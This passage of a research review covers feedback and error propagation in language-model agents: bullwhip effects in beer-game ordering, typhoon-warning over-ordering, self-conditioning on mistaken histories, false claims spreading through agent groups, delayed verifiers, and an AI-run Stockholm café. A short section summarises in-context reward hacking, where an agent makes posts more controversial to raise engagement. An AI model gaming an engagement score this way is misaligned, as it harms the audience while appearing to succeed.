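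Long and colleagues fixed customer demand at 4 cases every week so that any difference between runs had to start with the agents. The orders still differed, modestly near the retailer and more strongly further up the chain and later in the game. Students in a study by Croson and colleagues had also disturbed a chain with a constant demand of 4, so both people and language models can set off swings in orders without a change in demand.

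A mathematical model suggests why small differences grow. Each stage follows an order-up-to policy and counts everything it has on order, but each week its target contains a small random error. If this week's target is one case too high, the stage orders one case too many now and one too few next week. Errors with a variance of 1 therefore add 2 to the variance of its orders. The next stage can't distinguish these orders from real demand, so it amplifies them in the same way. The variance grows at each further stage by a factor of at least

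Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ²/(2 − λ)

Here θ is the number of weeks of demand that the target covers, and λ is the weight that the forecast gives to the newest figure. With θ at 3 and λ at one-third, Γ is 4.2, the same as for the earlier section's retailer with exponential smoothing. If the errors at every stage have a variance of 1, the first stage's orders differ between runs with a variance of at least 2. At the fourth stage, the factory, the variance is at least 2 × (1 + 4.2 + 4.2² + 4.2³), or about 194, so errors of about one case at each stage produce a typical difference of about 14 cases.

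Every stage in this model accounts for the orders it has placed but not yet received, so agent bullwhip can occur even when no agent overlooks its supply line. The proof assumes that the errors are independent of one another and that orders can be negative. Long and colleagues use the model to illustrate the mechanism and do not claim that language models follow an order-up-to rule.

### What the variation costs

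The next table gives the total cost of 25-week beer games for three models not specially trained for the task, each over 30 runs. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean.

| Model | Mean cost | Cost of the worst run | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 1,772 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 2,103 | 52% |
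| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 406 | 26% |

For each model, the worst run cost roughly twice the average. GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Maverick would look interchangeable to a buyer who compared average costs, and either could produce a bill of almost 9,000 with no change in demand or instructions. (Long and colleagues' text gives the range of variation as 26 to 45 percent, which leaves out the 52 percent in their own table.)

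A model can be consistent and still perform badly. Among the models in the 20-week games, the older GPT-4o mini varied least between runs, with a coefficient of variation of 13 percent, but its average cost of 7,093 was more than three times GPT-5 mini's 2,142. Microsoft's Phi-4 and a version of DeepSeek-R1 broke basic ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases. A later section compares these costs with those of human teams and covers attempts to make the agents more consistent.

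### How far the results carry

The prompt may explain some of what looks like poor judgement. Long and colleagues report that untrained models neglect the supply line, but their example prompt for the retailer gives only its current stock and backlog, the incoming order, its last order and its last delivery. An order takes at least three weeks to arrive, so about three are usually outstanding, and an agent cannot count those its prompt omits. The template has an optional line for goods on order, but the default runs apparently left it empty, since Long and colleagues treat such information as an extra. Amar's prompts included six periods of history, and those agents referred to incoming shipments. The models also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is too early to call supply-line neglect a fixed trait of language models.

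These studies are also limited by the models they tested. The strongest were GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, both released in 2025. Amar tested newer but small models with little reasoning. In Jiang and colleagues' games, the reasoning models had clearly lower variance than the standard ones but still amplified demand. Stronger models may well do better still, but none of these experiments tested a late-2026 frontier model at high reasoning effort.

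Short games can show orders growing more variable up the chain, but not whether the swings would die out if the chain ran for a year. The swings in Sterman's games took 21 weeks on average, while the games that Amar, Jiang and colleagues, and Long and colleagues ran lasted between 12 and 25 periods, little more than one full swing at most. In short games, the ratio of order variance to demand variance is also sensitive to single decisions. If customer demand in a 12-period game has a variance of 4, and a company orders 12 units every time except once, when it orders 24, that one order gives it a ratio of 2.75.

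The number of runs matters most for rare failures. If one game in 30 goes badly wrong, a trial of three games will miss it nine times out of ten. Long and colleagues' 30 runs are much better, but they would still have about a three-in-four chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 100 games. A firm that runs hundreds of ordering loops every day would see such a failure within days.

Amar's agents also received accurate figures about their own stock, and the program announced the fire to all of them as fact. Real agents also have to act on warnings that may be wrong, such as the typhoon forecasts in the next section's study.

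## Ordering agents under uncertain warnings

A warning that a port may close gives an ordering agent time to stock up, but the agent has to order before anyone knows whether the port will close. Customers wait if it orders too little, and if it orders too much, it pays for storage and its suppliers see a surge in orders unrelated to customer demand. Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026) put four language models in this position in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*.

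In this adaptation of the beer game, a retailer buys from a wholesaler, the wholesaler from an importer, and the importer from an overseas factory whose goods arrive through a port. Each period is one day, and stock and backlogs cost as much per day as they do per week in the standard game. Customers buy 0 to 8 units a day, 4 on average. An order normally takes four days to arrive. Copies of the same model run all four companies, each prompted to minimise the total cost of the whole chain. Each agent sees only its own company's figures, including the number of units it has on order.

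A typhoon is due on day 18, with a 50 percent chance of closing the port from day 17 to day 19. Joo and colleagues based this figure on 1,501 cases in which a storm passed within 400 km of a port, 46 percent of which disrupted traffic. After reopening, the port can handle only 5 units a day, so the 12-unit backlog from a closure would take until about day 31 to clear.

On day 11 all four companies receive a warning that puts the chance of closure at 50 percent. On day 15 an update raises it to 70 percent if the storm is approaching or lowers it to 30 percent if it is turning away. These probabilities are accurate, so the port closes after 70 percent of the updates that raise the chance. On day 16 the port authority announces its decision. Because of the four-day wait, only orders the importer places by day 12 can arrive before a closure. The update comes too late to build stock, though an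 agent can still use it to stop ordering more.

Joo and colleagues ran every chain with and without the warnings and weighted each possible course of the storm by its probability. They calculated the value of the warnings to each chain as the difference in expected cost between the two cases.

### How large a buffer pays off

For comparison, Joo and colleagues ran a chain with an order-up-to policy. While a warning is in force, the importer raises its target by the shortage it should expect:

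buffer = probability of closure × days closed × daily demand

Under the first warning this is 0.5 × 3 × 4 = 6 units. The update changes it to 8.4 or 3.6.

Across 1,000 sequences of customer demand, the best option was for only the importer to hold a buffer, at half this size. It saved 6.3 per run, about 1 percent of the chain's cost. The full buffer roughly broke even, and a buffer four times the full size added 110.9 to the cost.

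The full buffer was too big even in the runs where the storm approached and the port closed. It cut backlog costs at the retailer, wholesaler and importer by 41.9, but added 16.0 in storage costs at those companies and 13.4 in costs at the factory, which could not fill the sudden extra orders at once. The net saving was 12.5, compared with 16.5 for the half-size buffer. When the port stayed open after the same update, the full buffer added 18.0 to the chain's cost. The formula estimates the expected shortage correctly but leaves out the cost of preparing for it.

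Joo and colleagues repeated the comparison in eight other settings, including a shorter closure, more accurate updates and a doubled backlog cost. The best buffer was always a quarter or half of what the formula gives.

When all four companies held a buffer, none of the sizes tried saved money, and the full buffer cost 62.8. The retailer and wholesaler drew stock away from the importer just before its supply stopped. This resembles the shortage gaming described earlier, except that a forecast alone triggers it.

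### What the models ordered

Joo and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.2 Sol, all at low reasoning effort, on ten of the demand sequences. The second column below shows how many more units the chain ordered from day 11 to day 15 when the storm was approaching than the same chain ordered without a warning. The third column shows that number divided by 14.0, the number of extra units ordered by the benchmark chain with the full importer buffer.

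| Model | Extra units ordered | Relative to benchmark | Rise in expected cost due to the warning | Sequences with a higher cost | Share of the rise from runs with the port open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 12.5 | 0.89 | 17.0 | 5 of 10 | 83% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 25.7 | 1.84 | 26.3 | 7 of 10 | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46.8 | 3.34 | 61.9 | 10 of 10 | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 33.1 | 2.36 | 169.4 | 10 of 10 | 44% |

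The warning raised the average cost of every model's chain, by about 3 percent for Terra, 4 percent for Sol, 7 percent for Opus and 16 percent for Sonnet. The increases for Opus and Sonnet are statistically significant. If the warning made no difference, costs would change in the same direction in all ten sequences only about twice in a thousand experiments. The increases for Terra and Sol could easily be due to chance, although Sol did significantly worse than the half-size importer buffer. Ten sequences are too few to detect a small effect, and even the half-size buffer's gain is not distinguishable from zero on them.

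The last column shows how much of the loss came from false alarms, meaning runs in which the port stayed open. The forecast was not wrong in those runs, since the port should stay open after half of all 50 percent warnings. A firm that tested its agents only on real closures would miss most of the loss for Terra and Sol and nearly half of it for the other two. On average, the warning did not save money for any model's chain, even when the port closed.

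Opus and Sonnet also had the least reason to prepare, because their chains already held so much stock in normal weather that an unannounced closure raised their costs by only about 15, compared with 55 for the lean order-up-to chain.

Every prompt showed where the port was, but the Sol, Opus and Sonnet retailers and wholesalers also stocked up. In the approaching-storm runs, the Opus retailer ordered 5.8 extra units and the Opus wholesaler ordered 9.9, while the benchmark's retailer and wholesaler ordered none.

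All four models responded to the update, ordering more on average when the storm was approaching than when it was turning away. But most of the extra stock was already on order by then, and agents could not cancel orders. After the storm turned away, the benchmark ordered 1.9 units less than it would have without a warning. Terra's orders were about normal, and Sonnet still ordered 5.4 units more than normal.

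Joo and colleagues suggest that daily ordering itself encouraged the over-reaction. An order-up-to policy that raises its target by 6 units orders 6 extra units once. An agent that adds 2 units every day while the warning is in force has ordered 10 extra units by day 15, though each order looks modest. The Opus importer behaved somewhat like this, ordering about 2.4 extra units a day under a 50 percent warning. The coffee-shop agent made a similar mistake when it kept correcting a surplus it had already dealt with. In another benchmark that Joo and colleagues cite, models that read hurricane forecasts and gave a single answer often set the alert level too low. The contrast between over-reaction in repeated orders and under-reaction in single answers fits this explanation, though the tasks also differ in other ways.

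### Testing whether agents count what is on the way

The amount ordered during the warning does not explain Sonnet's loss. Sonnet lost 169.4, while order-up-to chains that ordered as much extra stock lost only 23 to 37. Joo and colleagues looked for other causes with a *regression*, a statistical method that weights possible influences to best reproduce an agent's orders. The influences included stock minus backlog, units on order, the incoming order, the stated chance of closure, and the agent's own previous order.

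The Opus importer ordered 0.25 units less for each extra unit in stock and 0.21 units less for each extra unit on order. It therefore gave units on order 84 percent as much weight as units in stock, compared with 34 percent for Sterman's average player. The table below shows ranges across the four companies that each model ran. The last two columns again cover only runs with an approaching storm, and the final column covers only those in which the port closed.

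| Model | Share of a stock gap closed per day | Share of supply line counted | Extra orders placed on days 11 and 12 | Change in orders on days 16–19 due to the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 13–28% | 69–90% | 51% | −4.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 14–25% | 47–80% | 45% | −5.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18–25% | 52–84% | 38% | −12.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6–8% | 27% at most | 27% | +30.8 |

Sonnet ordered more at the retailer and the factory when more stock was already on its way. The effect is clear at the retailer but borderline at the factory.

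Sonnet also ordered at the wrong time. It placed barely a quarter of its extra orders on the two days when they could still get through the port before it closed, and it kept ordering after the closure. Its wholesaler drained the importer's stock, which the importer could not refill because the reopened port let through only 5 units a day. The importer's backlog rose from 64 to 191 unit-days (one unit-day is one unit owed for one day).

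Sonnet counted the least of its supply line and lost the most. Across the four models, the association between counting less and losing more depends heavily on Sonnet. It does not hold among the other three, since Opus counted about as much as Sol and lost more than twice as much. Sonnet also held the most stock, corrected gaps the most slowly and ordered the latest, and any of these could have added to its loss.

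The regression has a weakness, because an agent that orders heavily for several days has both a large supply line and large orders, even if it never looks at the supply line. Joo and colleagues included the previous order to reduce this problem, but that may not remove it.

The stability limits derived earlier are also evidence against the simplest explanation. Sonnet's gain was at most 0.08, far below the limit of 0.445 for a four-day wait, so neglecting the supply line should not have been enough to produce growing swings. It seems more likely that Sonnet kept adding stock in response to the warning and then corrected the excess too weakly.

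Joo and colleagues propose a direct test, adding the inventory position to the prompt to see whether the loss shrinks. Sonnet already had the number of units on order, so the change should help if it did badly because it failed to combine that number with its stock. *Ask, Clarify, Optimize* (2026) offers some indirect support for this explanation. It compares GPT-4o with a conventional optimisation program on inventory problems and traces GPT-4o's losses partly to poor handling of orders in transit. Giving GPT-4o the exact parameters did not significantly improve its results, which suggests that it had trouble working out how much to order even with the facts.

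### Steady orders in normal weather

When there was no warning and the port stayed open, all four models had average bullwhip ratios below 1 at every stage. In Amar's games without a fire, the models' ratios ranged from 7 to 130.

Much of this gap is unrelated to language models. Amar's scripted order-up-to rule had ratios of 6 to 41, while the typhoon study's had ratios of 1.06 to 1.19. Amar's rule kept updating its forecast from recent orders, which amplifies swings, whereas the typhoon study's rule had a fixed target.

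The same behaviour also produces a much higher ratio in Amar's game than in the typhoon chain. Suppose an agent orders twice the average one period and nothing the next. In the typhoon chain, its orders alternate between 8 and 0, a variance of 16. Customer demand has a variance of 6.7, so the ratio is 2.4. In Amar's game, the orders alternate between 24 and 0, a variance of 144. Customers want 12 units, give or take 3, which is a variance of 4 if 3 is the largest deviation and 9 if it is the standard deviation. The ratio is therefore between 16 and 36.

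Even so, an agent that batched like this in the typhoon chain would have had a ratio above 2, so those agents did order more evenly. Their prompt may have helped by telling all of them that customers buy 0 to 8 units a day with equal probability. An agent that knows this can order about 4 a day and let its stock absorb the variation. In Amar's game, only the retailer saw a forecast range. The incentives also differed. Amar's agents each maximised their own company's score, and storage cost them $1 per period on goods worth $40 to $100, so an oversized order cost little. Amar's small models and short games may also have mattered. Reasoning effort was low in both studies, so it can't explain the difference.

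Jiang and colleagues' experiment matches the typhoon study more closely, with the same customer demand, costs and starting stock and almost the same delays. In that setting, a scripted rule that followed recent demand showed no significant amplification, but the models did amplify swings. Neither the measure nor the demand pattern can explain this. The models were older than those in the typhoon study, each agent had to minimise its own cost, and the published prompts left out the range of demand and the total on order. No experiment has changed these features one at a time. Removing the range of demand and the total on order from the typhoon prompt would be an inexpensive first test.

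A low ratio does not prove that an agent orders well, because an agent that barely reacts to its stock level will order steadily whether or not that level is sensible. In normal weather, Opus's chain cost 44 percent more than the order-up-to chain and Sonnet's cost 77 percent more, mainly because both held too much stock.

Sonnet's trouble during the typhoon would also have been hard to detect from the ratio. When the storm approached and the port closed, the ratio at Sonnet's importer was 1.47, close to the 1.38 at the importer in the benchmark chain with the full buffer. But in those runs, the warning had raised the cost of Sonnet's chain by 204 and lowered the benchmark's by 25.

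### Alerts that can create a shortage

The agents' orders could not change whether the typhoon closed the port, but an alert about scarce goods can affect the scarcity itself. *ShortageSim* (Cui, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) simulated drug shortages with language models acting as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the manufacturers and a hospital buyer. In one experiment, the FDA agent either issued alerts only after a shortage was confirmed or also warned of possible disruptions. The early warnings raised the buyer's average stockpiling from 7.7 to 16.9 percent but left total supply largely unchanged, because manufacturers doubted that the extra demand would last.

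Under the simulation's rules, such warnings can lead to more warnings. The simulation measures a shortage as the buyer's orders minus supply, and at the start the manufacturers can produce exactly what patients need. If the buyer responds to an alert by ordering 30 percent more, as it did in one example, the simulation can record a shortage even though patients need no more of the drug than before. The FDA agent sees the shortage but not the buyer's stock, so it may mistake hoarding for need and issue another alert. Cui and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

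Alerts issued after a confirmed shortage seemed to help. With them, simulated shortages lasted on average 4.5 percent longer than the real ones they were modelled on, compared with 19.1 percent longer without any announcements. However, those figures come from GPT-4o. With alerts in place, changing only the model gave results ranging from 36 percent too short to 19 percent too long.

It is hard to tell from the stockpiling result whether the buyer over-reacted. The buyer's instructions list FDA alerts as a reason to stockpile, and being one unit short costs 11 times as much as storing a unit for a quarter. Stockpiling may well have been the right decision for the buyer, even if it was bad for the market.

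### Agents that order too little

These models sometimes order too little rather than too much. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) had models buy fruit and vegetables for a simulated wholesaler over 90 days. All nine models they examined in detail, including Opus 5.5, bought 5 to 42 percent less than a fixed buying rule did, and runs that bought less also earned less.

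Spoilage and limited cash give a buyer reasons for caution that were absent in the typhoon chain, but the agents stocked less than even their own forecasts called for. In 107 of the 136 cases where an agent wrote down a demand forecast, it stocked less than 60 percent of that amount. GPT-6 Astra noted that broccoli had been out of stock for seven straight days but kept its orders small, and broccoli was out of stock on nine of the next ten days.

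Under-ordering can lead to more under-ordering in this simulation, as it did with the café's sandwiches. Sales records do not show what walk-in customers would have bought if the shelf had not been empty, and in most of the simulated quarters, restaurants that received short deliveries ordered less in the following weeks. Bansal and colleagues replayed 50 episodes in which GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol had written that it should restock. With the orders placed this time, the business gained 1.3 to 2.7 percent of sales. The agents had assessed the situation correctly in their notes but mostly did not act on them.

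## Agents that build on their own or one another's text

In the ordering experiments, most misreadings were about stock, deliveries or demand. A language-model agent also works from text that it or another agent wrote earlier, and a mistake in that text can spread even when every figure from outside is correct.

Text written by agents can become input again in several ways. In a long exchange, the surrounding program adds each reply to the prompt for the next one. An agent may save a table or a note and open it again days later, and in a group, one agent's message goes into another's prompt. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how a small slip, such as a missing filter in an early query, can end up in a saved table that every later step reuses. The final answer is then wrong even though it agrees with everything in the agent's files. As the work gets longer, agents increasingly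 patch individual steps instead of rechecking the assumption behind them.

A chain of agents is a closed loop only if an agent's output can return to it as input. If a research agent gives a wrong date to a writing agent, which passes it to an editing agent, the error normally stops there. But if the research agent later reads the edited article and takes it as confirmation, the date can circulate indefinitely. Errors can also do plenty of damage in a one-way chain.

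### Mistakes that stay in the prompt

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave language models a long task made of very easy steps. The prompt assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. Each turn named one word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

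Some of this is arithmetic, since a model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has only a 50 percent chance of completing 69 steps without an error. But accuracy on individual turns also fell as the job went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the fall reflects new mistakes rather than old ones carried forward.

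To find the cause, they replaced the model's earlier answers with planted ones and varied the share that were wrong. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. They call this *self-conditioning* and suggest that it happens because models learn in training to continue a text in the way it has gone so far. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after an error-free history but still got worse when the history contained mistakes.

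This is true feedback within a single agent, and researchers can measure its strength by planting errors in the agent's history. Suppose a model errs on 2 percent of turns after a clean history and 52 percent after an entirely wrong one, and the rate rises linearly with the share of wrong answers in between. If the model runs on its own answers, its error rate *e* settles where e = 0.02 + 0.5e, which gives 4 percent. If an entirely wrong history raised the rate to 92 percent, the model would settle at 20 percent. Such feedback can multiply a small error rate many times without making the model fail on every turn.

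Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not self-condition, even when every answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues give two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to solve the task instead of continuing the text, and their earlier reasoning was no longer in the prompt to influence them. Self-conditioning may therefore matter less for current reasoning models, but this test covered only one model family.

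Showing only the most recent turns helped models without such reasoning. Asking them to recheck earlier work had mixed results, because rechecking used up space in the prompt and introduced new mistakes. Trimming the history is safe here because the model needs only the latest total, but trimming an ordering agent's list of pending deliveries would not be safe.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) finds instead that agents fail at longer, more realistic tasks because they rarely catch or reverse a single early mistake, not because they make mistakes more often. The two accounts are compatible, because a model that never self-conditions can still add every later number correctly to a total that went wrong on turn 3.

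### When the record does not match the world

In Sinha and colleagues' task, correcting wrong answers in the history before the agent continues would prevent further harm, because nothing exists outside the text. But if an agent has already placed an order or changed a database, editing its history will not undo that action.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested what happens when an agent's history is corrected but the error remains in its environment. In one experiment, agents used tools to fill in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan. Pakhomov and colleagues stopped 319 runs after the agent had entered a wrong value, edited the history in different ways, and had another model take over from the same point. They then measured how many of the next two or three unfinished or wrong entries the new model got right.

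A note that pointed out the mistake and gave the correct value raised this share to 66 percent, compared with 51 percent for an equally long note with no useful content. In another version, the researchers rewrote the history so that the first agent appeared to have entered the correct value, although the grid still held the wrong one. The share fell to 44 percent, compared with 50 percent for the unedited history. The same correct value therefore helped or hurt depending on how it appeared, but the note and the rewritten entry differed in position, apparent author and whether the wrong value remained visible, so the experiment cannot show which of these mattered most.

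A second experiment used AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. After an agent changed a database, Pakhomov and colleagues either kept the change or reversed it, and gave the next model a receipt reporting either success or failure. The table shows how often the next model completed the whole task, averaged over GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

| Receipt | Change missing from database | Change present in database |
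|---|---|---|
| Reports success | 28% | 49% |
| Reports failure | 45% | 38% |

In both columns, the accurate receipt gave the better result. The bottom right cell matches the earlier example of the agent that wrongly concluded an order had failed and sent it again. The top left cell is the opposite case, in which the agent relies on an order that does not exist. In six of the eight models tested, the benefit of a success receipt clearly depended on whether the change was really there.

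It is less clear how often such mismatches arise in practice. All 72 database changes reported as successful in the original AppWorld runs had taken effect, so the researchers had to create the mismatch themselves. Agents declared 1,074 runs of the grid task finished, and 393 of those still contained a wrong value that a tool had confirmed as entered.

### Feedback through an audience or a score

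An agent's text can also change what people do, and their reactions then shape the agent's next text. Pan and colleagues described this in *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024). In one of their examples, an agent trying to increase engagement on Twitter reads its earlier posts and makes the next ones more controversial, which increases both engagement and toxicity. *In-context reward hacking* means that what a model reads while working, without any further training, leads it to pursue its goal in a way that causes harmful side effects.

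The Twitter agent can do harm without misreading anything. Its engagement figures may be accurate, but they don't measure the harm, so each success encourages more of the same. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) extended the idea to reinforcement learning within the prompt, in which a model improves by reading about its earlier attempts, and found that this can lead honest models to reward hack. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) studied the problem in models that repeatedly revise their own work.

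### One false claim in a group

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) followed a single false claim through groups of three or four agents built with six popular software frameworks. The claim was a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. An agent counted as adopting the claim if its output repeated or relied on it without rejecting it. In five of the frameworks, every agent adopted the claim in every run. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89.2 percent did. Making one agent a reviewer did not reliably stop the spread.

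These figures depend on where the claim started. Xie and colleagues put it in the first agent's instructions, which a language model is very likely to follow. When they inserted a false claim as an ordinary message, it rarely reached the final output, although it did so in 46.7 percent of runs in one MetaGPT setting. Presenting the message as company policy raised the rate to between 85 and 100 percent in five frameworks. In LangGraph, where a supervisor directs the other agents, a claim that began with the supervisor reached every agent, while one that began with a worker had an average reach of 9.7 percent.

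Xie and colleagues also give a condition for when a claim should take off:

β·ρ > δ

Here β is the chance that one agent passes the claim to another in a round, and δ is the rate at which agents drop it. ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the table of who reads whom, and it measures how strongly the connections form loops. It is 4 when five agents all read one another and 2 when one agent exchanges messages with four others. It is 0 in a one-way chain, which has no loops.

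The condition can therefore never hold in a chain, yet the claim still reached 89 to 100 percent of agents in the two chain-based frameworks because almost every agent passed it to the next. The condition describes growth that sustains itself, but a claim can travel down a line of four agents without any feedback. In the other four frameworks, the claim can return to agents that already passed it on, but the number of agents that adopted it doesn't show whether receiving it again made any of them more committed to it.

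The evidence that errors become harder to correct over time is also weaker than it looks. Xie and colleagues counted 1.0 polluted rounds when they intervened at step 2 and 3.9 when they intervened at step 6, which they take as a sign of growing resistance to correction. But more errors will accumulate before a late correction even if it works just as well as an early one.

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) instead measured the damage to final answers. They ran the same questions with and without an injected error, using three Qwen models in six kinds of agent group. When all the agents that read the shared task saw the error, accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When only one agent saw it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. The error had to spread between agents only in the single-agent case, and it usually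 did little harm there. A misreading that all agents share from the start is more dangerous because none of them has a correct version to compare it with.

Letting messages travel back to earlier agents did not by itself make a group fragile. In tests with Qwen2.5-14B where every agent saw the error, accuracy fell from 38 to 8 percent in a group whose agents exchanged messages widely, but only from 34 to 28 percent in a group that used rounds of feedback.

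To predict how far errors would spread, Yu and colleagues estimated how strongly each agent's output changed when its input changed, then multiplied these effects along every path through the group. The predictions ranked the conditions well, with an average correlation of 0.84, against 0.47 for a direct estimate from the injected error to the final answer. They were only slightly better than the direct estimate at predicting the size of the effect. The method treats each round of feedback as a new agent further along a one-way chain. This works for a fixed number of rounds but cannot show whether errors would grow or die out if the exchange continued.

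Errors can also shrink as models read one another's answers. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had two or three models answer a question in turn, each reading all the previous answers. Each model answered only once, so the chain did not loop. The researchers split every answer into separate claims and scored each claim from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning weaker support from the evidence. In chains of three models, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last.

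Much of the improvement may come from the order of the models, because the later ones may simply have been less prone to unsupported claims. GPT-5.3 apparently always answered first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 third, since Llama's overall score equals the final score of the three-model lines. A separate comparison of different orders suggests some real correction, because GPT-5.3 scored about 0.33 when it answered last, compared with 0.418 when it answered first. The number of runs in that comparison is not reported.

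Later answers contained fewer unsupported claims partly because they left claims out. From one answer to the next, 54.6 percent of the tracked claims were corrected or became less doubtful, 7.3 percent got worse, and 11.4 percent disappeared. Factual accuracy in the lines of three still fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

### Corrections that arrive too late

One remedy is to check the agents' claims. Xie and colleagues built a checker that holds each message, blocks claims that contradict confirmed ones, and returns them to the agent for rewriting. They report that it kept the error out of the final result in at least 89 percent of runs. Holding messages takes time, but if the agents keep talking while a checker works, its corrections will apply to what they said some rounds ago.

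Itkin models this situation with the delayed equation from the section on single loops. Each agent's position is a number, and its error is the distance from the truth. In every round the agents move towards their colleagues, some of whom hold verified answers, while a verifier pushes them towards the truth in proportion to their error *d* rounds earlier. In the simplest case the error x follows

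x(t+1) = (1 − m)·x(t) − k·x(t−d)

where *m* is the pull from verified colleagues and *k* is the strength of the correction. Without the colleagues, this is the equation for an agent that ignores its supply line, which here consists of the verifier's own pending corrections.

Colleagues who respond at once make the group more stable. When the verifier's messages arrive two rounds late, a pull of 0.3 raises the limit on the correction from 0.618, derived earlier, to 0.71. But if colleagues' messages arrive as late as the verifier's, the sum of the pull and the correction must stay below 0.618. A pull of 0.3 and a correction of 0.4 would then produce growing swings, though the same values are safe when colleagues respond at once.

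If some agents keep pushing the group towards a wrong answer, a weak correction leaves a larger error than a strong one. The group settles at an error equal to the push per round divided by the sum of the pull and the correction (m + k). With a push of 1 and a pull of 0.1, a correction of 0.4 leaves an error of 2, and a correction of 0.6 leaves 1.4. A correction of 0.8 would leave 1.1, but with a two-round delay it is above the limit of 0.65, so the group never settles.

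Itkin's equations assume that agents respond to corrections in this way, so the experiments matter more for judging real systems. In one experiment, three agents repeatedly estimated the answers to eight numerical questions. Code outside the model took each agent's current estimate, subtracted half of either the current error or the error from five rounds earlier, and offered the result as a suggestion. The agents were prompted to follow the suggestion and their peers, and to ignore outside knowledge. A correction of 0.5 exceeds the limit of 0.285 for a five-round delay, so it should produce swings.

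The delay clearly increased the variability of the group's error in five of the six models tested, and the sixth, Mistral-Nemo, showed a less certain increase. With Qwen3.6-35B, the variability was nearly five times as large with the delay as without it. With the delay, estimates overshot the truth in both directions in 58 to 100 percent of runs, depending on the model, compared with at most 4 percent without it.

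This is true feedback, but the outside code knew the correct answers and imposed the rule that caused the swings. The experiment shows that language models will pass on a badly tuned correction, but not that ordinary fact-checking works like one. The five-model result also comes from an exploratory analysis of all the runs. Itkin had planned to use only runs in which the estimates moved enough, but two models had no such runs when there was no delay. A later check found that the saved delay labels were one round too high, and Itkin withdrew a claim that only weak corrections made promptly were stable. The saved data don't include the models' full replies, so nobody can check how accurately the program extracted the numbers.

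Itkin then ran a larger study, with 400 factual questions and complete records, to test whether a delay in checking made the share of wrong answers fluctuate more. Three agents debated each question alongside four that always gave wrong answers, while a verifier responded either at once or after a five-round delay. But the agents often declined to answer, and Itkin could not count those replies as right or wrong. Depending on how those replies are counted, the average change in fluctuation lies between −0.21 and +0.21 on one set of questions and between −0.14 and +0.13 on the other, on a scale where the largest possible fluctuation is 0.5. The delay could therefore have made the group less steady, steadier or neither. The study also had no runs without a verifier, so Itkin could not compare late checking with no checking.

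## Shops and cafés run by AI agents

Andon Labs, a San Francisco company, gives AI agents real businesses to run and watches what happens. Its best-known experiment is a café in Stockholm that opened on 18 April 2026 (Business Today, 2026). An agent called Mona, running on Google's Gemini, hired two baristas, negotiated with suppliers and ordered the stock. It gave the baristas instructions over Slack, a workplace messaging service.

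On 4 May, Andon Labs published its own account of the first two weeks. According to the summary in PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, Mona placed ten orders with one disposables supplier in 48 hours, wasting $106 on delivery fees. It also missed the main wholesaler's deadline five times and had to place expensive emergency orders with a grocery delivery service. One of these arrived at 5 a.m., and a barista had to come in on his day off.

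*Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's list of odd purchases, which includes 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes, 6,000 napkins and 3,000 nitrile gloves. The baristas displayed the strangest items on a "Hall of Shame" shelf. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona also ordered too much bread on some days and on others ordered it too late, so sandwiches came off the menu.

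### Orders that drop out of the context window

Hanna Petersson, a member of Andon Labs' technical staff, blamed Mona's limited *context window*, the amount of text a model can take in at once. She told the Associated Press that when old orders fall outside the window, Mona "completely forgets what she has ordered in the past".

If so, Mona had the same fault as the first coffee-shop agent, which stopped counting its orders as soon as it placed them, except that Mona stopped counting them later. The damage then depends on how long an order stays in the context window compared with how long delivery takes.

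Suppose a café runs out of napkins and its agent orders a box. Delivery takes 48 hours, the agent checks the shelf every half hour, and each order stays in its context for ten hours. For the first ten hours, the agent sees the order and doesn't place another. Then the order drops out of its context while the shelf is still empty, so the agent orders a second box, and it does the same after 20, 30 and 40 hours. Five boxes arrive, although the agent read the shelf correctly every time. The number of boxes is the delivery time divided by the time an order stays in context, rounded up, so the agent would order only one box if delivery took less than ten hours.

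Orders drop out of the context window as new text fills it, so they drop out sooner on a busy day. Willison quotes Andon Labs as saying that after a mistake, Mona often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change the order. Those emails and the replies also take up space, so correcting one bad order could push other orders out of the context.
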